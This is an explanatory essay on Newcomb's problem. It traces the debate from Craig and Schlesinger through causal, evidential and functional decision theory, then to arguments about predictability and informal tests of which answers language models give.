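The last column relies on backtracking counterfactuals, which are statements about what the past would have been if a later choice had been different. According to Craig, Schlesinger's well-wisher assumes that the contents would stay the same whichever choice his friend made. A well-wisher who backtracked would favour one-boxing whatever he saw. He would be glad that his friend was about to take one box if he saw the million, and sorry that his friend was about to take both if he saw an empty box. Craig adds that such a well-wisher would have little use for advice or hope, since a glance into the box would tell him what his friend was going to choose.

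This removes the contradiction that Schlesinger found in one-boxing, because the perfect well-wisher would now advise taking one box. Craig treats the predictor's admission the same way. If asked whether a one-boxer would have lost anything by taking both boxes, the predictor would say yes, because in that case it would have left out the million.

Schmidt later answered the well-wisher without relying on God. His predictors are tiny beings who measure the particles in a person's body and calculate what the person will do up to 24 hours ahead. A player asks them why he shouldn't follow the imagined advice of an observer who can see what they have left him. They reply that before the forecast they recommend leaving the smaller sum, since they would foresee this and award the million, and that after the forecast advice is futile. But a two-boxer can agree that it pays to be someone the predictors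 expect to leave the smaller sum, and still deny that leaving it is right after the forecast.

### A God who foreknows and a forecaster who guesses well

Craig's answer works best when the predictor is God. He borrows a short argument from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga:

- If the chooser were to take both boxes, God would have believed that he would.
- If he were to take both and God had believed this, God would have left the opaque box empty.
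- So if he were to take both, the opaque box would be empty.

A parallel argument shows that if the chooser were to take one box, the million would be there. Craig notes that most theists think God *cannot* err, not just that he never does. If so, there is no possible situation in which the chooser takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Even someone who dislikes backtracking must accept this, because the choice cannot change while both the million and God's belief stay as they were.

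Mackie and others had objected that a choice could affect an earlier prediction only by backward causation. Craig replied that the choice doesn't cause God's belief. The choice makes a statement about the future true, and God knows all true statements. Craig also argued that the chooser is still free, since God's foreknowledge implies only that the chooser *will not* choose otherwise, not that he can't. He admitted it is still strange that a one-boxer has to say he wouldn't have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, even though the boxes contained that amount.

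The case is stranger if the chooser can see the money. Craig says that someone who had resolved to take one box wouldn't change his mind on seeing the million, because he would know that if he took both, the million would turn out to be a hallucination or otherwise unreal. This contradicts Sorensen's first premise. Craig's view may be reasonable for someone who is certain that God has foreseen his choice, but it would be absurd to distrust one's eyes because a psychologist had a good record. The chooser would take both boxes and conclude that the psychologist had made a mistake.

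If the forecaster is fallible, we can ask what would happen if the chooser took both boxes and the forecast was wrong. Suppose the forecast came from a personality test he took last week. If he had acted differently today, we would normally say that he had acted out of character, not that he would have answered the test differently. The well-wisher's assumption that the boxes' contents would stay the same then looks natural.

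Craig relies here on Terence Horgan's 1981 argument that a chooser who is virtually certain that the predictor is right should ignore possibilities in which it is wrong. This argument has some force when the predictor almost never errs, but much less when four forecasts in ten are wrong, and Schlesinger meant his own argument to cover such predictors too. Horgan later called the debate a "hopeless stalemate" even for very good predictors, because a two-boxer can consistently keep treating the boxes' contents as fixed, as David Lewis does in *Why Aincha Rich*.

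Craig thought Horgan had conceded too much. He argued that because the dispute is about how to read counterfactuals, a defence of either reading shouldn't itself rely on them. He also recommended using Ferejohn's payoff table, which has columns for "predictor is right" and "predictor is wrong", to block the dominance argument. But these columns treat the forecast's accuracy as already settled, when it still depends on what the chooser does after the forecast is made. If the million is there, for example, taking both boxes makes the predictor wrong.

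Craig himself says that in Nozick's original problem the choice has no influence on the contents of the box, and compares it to the hereditary disease case. Anyone who backtracks from the choice to the contents of the box then has to explain why the man choosing a career shouldn't also backtrack and say that he would have had a different father if he had picked baseball.

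## Newcomb's problem in decision theory and in work on AI agents, 1978 to 2026

By the time Craig replied to Schlesinger, most decision theorists did not object to the predictor. They disagreed about which of the two principles of choice to give up. The distinction behind their disagreement is older than Schlesinger's paper and appears in *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), a private letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote on 21 May 1972, just after discovering Nozick's puzzle.

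### Two kinds of expected utility

The usual calculation weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Stalnaker proposed using the probability that the outcome would occur if one did the act. The two methods give different results when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. He wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat such a sign as a reason to act, since one would knowingly be changing the evidence and not the facts.

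Stalnaker would therefore take both boxes. He thought that someone who had just done so could sensibly bet against getting the million but needn't regret the choice, because choosing differently would have changed the fair odds on that bet without changing what was in the box.

His method also works for people who are unsure what causes what. A man might think there are two equally likely explanations for why smokers get cancer. Either smoking causes it, or a genetic tendency to cancer goes along with a nervous temperament that makes people smoke. The correlation gives him a reason not to smoke only to the extent that he believes the first explanation.

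Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned this idea into a general theory, first as a discussion paper and then in a book in 1978. In their view, someone facing a major decision should ask of each act what would happen if he performed it. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, writes V for the older kind of expected utility and U for the newer kind. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and let m be the chooser's probability that the million is in the opaque box:

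| | V | U if m is 10% | U if m is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $900,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | $101,000 | $101,000 | $901,000 |

V uses a different probability of the million in each row, because each choice is evidence about the forecast. U uses the same probability in both rows, because neither choice affects the box. The U of two-boxing is therefore $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever m is. Evidential decision theorists maximise V and causal decision theorists maximise U.

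This distinction removes the contradiction from Schlesinger's reductio. His well-wisher in effect calculates U after looking in the box, when m is either 0 or 1, while the argument for one-boxing relies on V. One act can have the higher V and the other the higher U. There is a contradiction only if a rational person must maximise both, and neither school thinks so. An evidential decision theorist can agree with everything the well-wisher sees and still take one box, and a causal decision theorist can accept the predictor's whole record and still take both.

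The distinction doesn't settle which quantity one should maximise. U also depends on reading "what would happen" as Schlesinger's well-wisher did, with the contents of the box held fixed. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Gibbard and Harper keep this reading even for an "infallible" predictor, one that is in fact always right. They deny that if someone who took one box had taken both, the predictor would have foreseen it.

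People often do backtrack in ordinary speech. We might say that if a man who insists on eight hours' sleep had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed earlier. Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that they don't mean counterfactuals in this way, but they still need a reason to base choices on the reading they prefer. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that their followers must either accept a theory much closer to evidential decision theory than it first looks, or stop using counterfactuals to define causal decision theory.

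### Lewis's answer to the millionaires

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis replied that there was no million for two-boxers to take when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people it expected to choose irrationally. This defence of two-boxing depends on the predictor's skill, which Schlesinger denied.

Lewis asked whether one-boxers must accept this excuse, or at least agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded that they need not, and gave his own reductio. Suppose the predictor changes its policy and leaves the million only when it expects the chooser to pick the option with the lower V, and the chooser knows this and trusts the forecast.

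- If one-boxing has the lower V, the million goes to expected one-boxers. One-boxing then makes the million nearly certain, so it has the higher V.
- If two-boxing has the lower V, the million goes to expected two-boxers, so two-boxing has the higher V.
- If the two are tied, the predictor never leaves the million, so two-boxing has the higher V by $1,000.

Every case leads to a contradiction, so the story is impossible. Unlike Schlesinger's reductio, this one doesn't depend on a claim about how anyone *ought* to choose, because the contradiction follows from the definition of V. Lewis also rejects only the policy, not the predictor's skill.

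Lewis called the result a standoff. If people can expect the predictor to reward one choice enough, that choice has the higher V, so one-boxers will never agree that it was irrational, while two-boxers can still say that it was.

### Predicting one's own choice

Isaac Levi defended a different limit on prediction in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), arguing that people who are still deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to their own options.

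Levi argued that a deliberating person's betting odds can't represent her beliefs about what she will choose. Suppose Anna can go to a concert or the cinema and prefers the concert. Someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she goes to the concert. She can buy the bet and then go, so any price below $10 leaves her better off. If the price she would pay measured her confidence, she would have to be certain of going to the concert. But then the cinema would no longer be a real possibility for her, and she would have nothing to decide.

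Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that the price Anna would pay for the bet combined with going to the concert doesn't show what she would pay for the bet alone. Levi replied that if Anna considers the bet alone, she is treating going to the concert as something she doesn't control, and then she isn't deliberating about whether to go.

Whichever of them is right, the argument works only because Anna can make herself win the bet. A friend who bets on what she will do that evening can't do that, so the argument doesn't stop the friend, or Newcomb's predictor, from giving odds. Levi's conclusion is more of a problem for Sorensen's reductio, which assumes that the chooser could know his final decision before acting on it. On Levi's view, he couldn't know it while the other option was still open.

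### Does certainty make a difference?

Some people who would take both boxes when the predictor has a 99% record hesitate when it is certain to be right. Arif Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that treating the two cases differently is irrational and reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion.

The arithmetic supports him. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds $10,000 to the V of one-boxing and takes $10,000 from the V of two-boxing, so the step from 99% to 100% matters as much as the step from 89% to 90%. For someone who maximises U, neither step matters. Certainty therefore has no special importance in either theory. It might for Craig, whose God *can't* be wrong, but Ahmed is discussing a predictor that is in fact certain to be right.

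Like Ahmed, Schlesinger thought that a little fallibility changes nothing. But Ahmed's point is only about what to choose, while Schlesinger concluded that even mediocre predictors are impossible. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take only one.

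### How predictable people are

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats the predictability of people as an unsolved problem in physics. He calls a system predictable if some physically possible technology would let an outsider learn enough about it, without destroying it, to calculate accurate probabilities for what it will do. Quantum mechanics might prevent this for brains, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If people's choices depend on details at the quantum level, no scanner could collect everything a predictor needs. Aaronson thinks known physics leaves open whether people are predictable in this sense.

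Aaronson gives little weight to arguments like Scriven's about forecasts that people could defy. He argues that Alice can predict Bob if she has slightly more computing power than he does and enough information about him, though getting that information is a serious obstacle. She can keep Bob from defying her forecast by sealing it in an envelope until he has acted.

Aaronson also rejects the kind of inference Schlesinger made. If minds could be copied, this would raise hard puzzles about rational choice, but he says these puzzles are not evidence that copying is impossible. He writes that the universe has shown no particular tendency "to cater to human philosophical prejudices".

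Aaronson takes it as obvious that people are somewhat predictable. He cites an experiment in which researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds in advance and with about 60% accuracy. He also once wrote a simple program that predicted which of two keys a user would press next from the pattern of earlier presses, with about 70% accuracy. Pressing a key isn't a deliberate choice about a million dollars, but it would be surprising if people became completely unpredictable as soon as money was involved.

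Neal argues that Newcomb's problem could actually happen with a predictor who uses only statistics about groups of people. He discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If the contestant knows that most such students take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty, and there is no Newcomb problem. In Neal's version, the contestant has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and doesn't know what her classmates think. If she considers herself typical of them, her own choice is evidence about theirs, and so about Cassandra's forecast.

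If a student thinks her background makes her unusual, though, Cassandra's success with other students is weak evidence about her own case. So not every method of this kind works, but Neal's argument requires only that some do. He recommends taking both boxes in these realistic cases, as Schlesinger would, but he thinks the predictor could exist.

People still appeal to free choice. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the website Arbital, lists "I have free will, so Omega can't predict me" among first reactions to the problem (Omega is the predictor). Others now argue in the opposite direction, that you don't act freely if someone can predict your act better than chance however hard you try to stop them. Like Bar-Hillel and Margalit, they accept the predictor and conclude that the choice isn't free.

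This test for freedom is stricter than Newcomb's problem requires. The predictor's record comes from people who were trying to get rich, not people doing everything they could to be unpredictable. Similarly, most users failed to fool Aaronson's program, but any of them could have done so by tossing a coin. So people can be predictable even when they are able to act unpredictably.

### Choosers that someone can run in advance

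If the chooser is a computer program, prediction can be easy, because anyone with a copy can give it the same problem beforehand and see what it chooses. The copy will give the same answer if it has the same input and the same random numbers. In *Solving Newcomb's paradox in real life*, a LessWrong user describes playing the predictor, with a language model as the chooser, and becoming convinced that one-boxing is right.

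Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which complicates this. Neal describes a similar difficulty with people. Suppose half the players take one box with 80% probability and the other half with 20% probability. A predictor who can tell the groups apart will be right 80% of the time. But a player who knows he has settled on 80% can infer that the predictor expected one-boxing. He then learns nothing more about what is in the box from the result of his own randomising, and taking both boxes is better by both V and U.

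The same would be true of a program that knew its own odds and used fresh random numbers. The conflict returns if the program doesn't know its odds, because its choice is then evidence about them, or if the predictor also copies the random numbers.

Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction of people would also require simulating their thoughts in detail beforehand. This may be beyond any possible technology. If it could be done, and if a simulated mind has experiences like a real one, the chooser couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so even a causal decision theorist could take one box.

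Even a small chance of being the simulation can justify one-boxing. Suppose she cares only about how much money the real person gets. If she is the simulation, one-boxing gains that person $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is then better if she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

### Leaving $1,000 in plain sight

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for one-boxing in *Functional Decision Theory* without supposing that the chooser might be a simulation. They assume that the predictor predicts by building a model of the chooser. She and an accurate model of her will reach the same decision, just as two calculators doing the same sum will show the same answer, though neither affects the other. She should therefore ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting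 the effects of the model producing the same output. In the ordinary problem, this leads her to take one box.

The theory differs from evidential decision theory in that it doesn't treat mere correlation as a reason to act. In a standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. On the simplest evidential reasoning, one should avoid smoking because it is a sign of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that one should smoke, because the lesion isn't a model of anybody's reasoning. Nozick's disease case has the same structure, so by their reasoning the man should go to graduate school.

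They then consider a version in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if it expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Schlesinger's invincible player faced much the same situation, and he always took both. So would causal and evidential decision theorists, since someone who can see the million has nothing more to learn about it from her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the $1,000. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and a chooser who takes both boxes if she sees no million, the two plans compare as follows:

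| Plan on seeing the million | Predictor right | Predictor wrong | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

The reason to stick to the plan is harder to see once the million is in front of her. Craig's one-boxer would have suspected a hallucination, but this chooser accepts that the money is real. She reasons that if her procedure led her to take both boxes on seeing a full one, she would probably be looking at an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her to a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. Once there, he gains nothing by paying, but people who wouldn't pay rarely get there. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is inconsistent to approve of paying the driver but not of leaving the $1,000.

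Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though people who leave the $1,000 usually end up richer. Lewis gave the same answer about the opaque box, and it seems stronger here, where the chooser can see what she is giving up. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they have no satisfactory account of what *would* follow if a fixed procedure gave a different answer from the one it gives. That is like asking what would follow if a correct sum came out differently. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) restates the theory and adds new cases against its two rivals.

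Correct prediction can be impossible if the chooser sees the money before choosing. In a similar version that Neal attributes to Gibbard and Harper, the chooser opens the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Suppose he takes the $1,000 if he finds the million and leaves it if he finds nothing. If the predictor expects him to take one box, it puts in the million, and he takes both. If it expects him to take both, it leaves the opaque box empty, and he takes only that one. Either prediction is therefore wrong, whatever one thinks about rational choice.

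He is Scriven's avoider again, except that he learns the forecast by seeing what is in the box. A predictor can forecast his choice without difficulty if the forecast stays hidden from him. The predictor in Yudkowsky and Soares's version can also handle him, because it forecasts only what he would do if he saw the million. It correctly predicts that he would take both boxes, so it leaves the box empty.

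### What language models choose

Language models mostly choose one box when given Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from 2025, reports this for several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, describes an informal follow-up with seven models from early 2026, four American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven took one box when asked for their "personal" answers. Philosophers are much more divided. In one survey the post cites, about 31% favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one, and 47% gave some other answer.

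The tester then asked whether the models would change their answers if the prize were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, this reverses the usual expected-utility argument:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,001 = about $991
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = about $1,010

One-boxing now has the higher V only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek calculated this and switched to two boxes. Kimi also switched, and Gemini became much less confident. Grok got the same figures as DeepSeek but stayed with one box, so it can't have been simply maximising V. Claude also stayed with one box, arguing that this would still bring $1,001 instead of $1,000. That is correct if the predictor never errs.

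The models that answered the smoking question all chose to smoke, Kimi with low confidence. Functional decision theory recommends both one-boxing and smoking. But the test was small, with little repetition, and the models' stated confidence changed with the wording. Their training data also probably included the puzzle and people's answers to it, and no money depended on what they said.

Training can shift these answers. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, another LessWrong post, reports how Kimi K2.6's answers changed after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks resembling a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins. In this dilemma, each twin does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The test had 130 questions on which a model could side with evidential decision theory, causal decision theory,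 both or neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from the evidential side to the causal side, and 2 had moved the other way. If each of those 26 changes were an independent coin toss, at least 24 would go to the causal side only about once in 190,000 tries.
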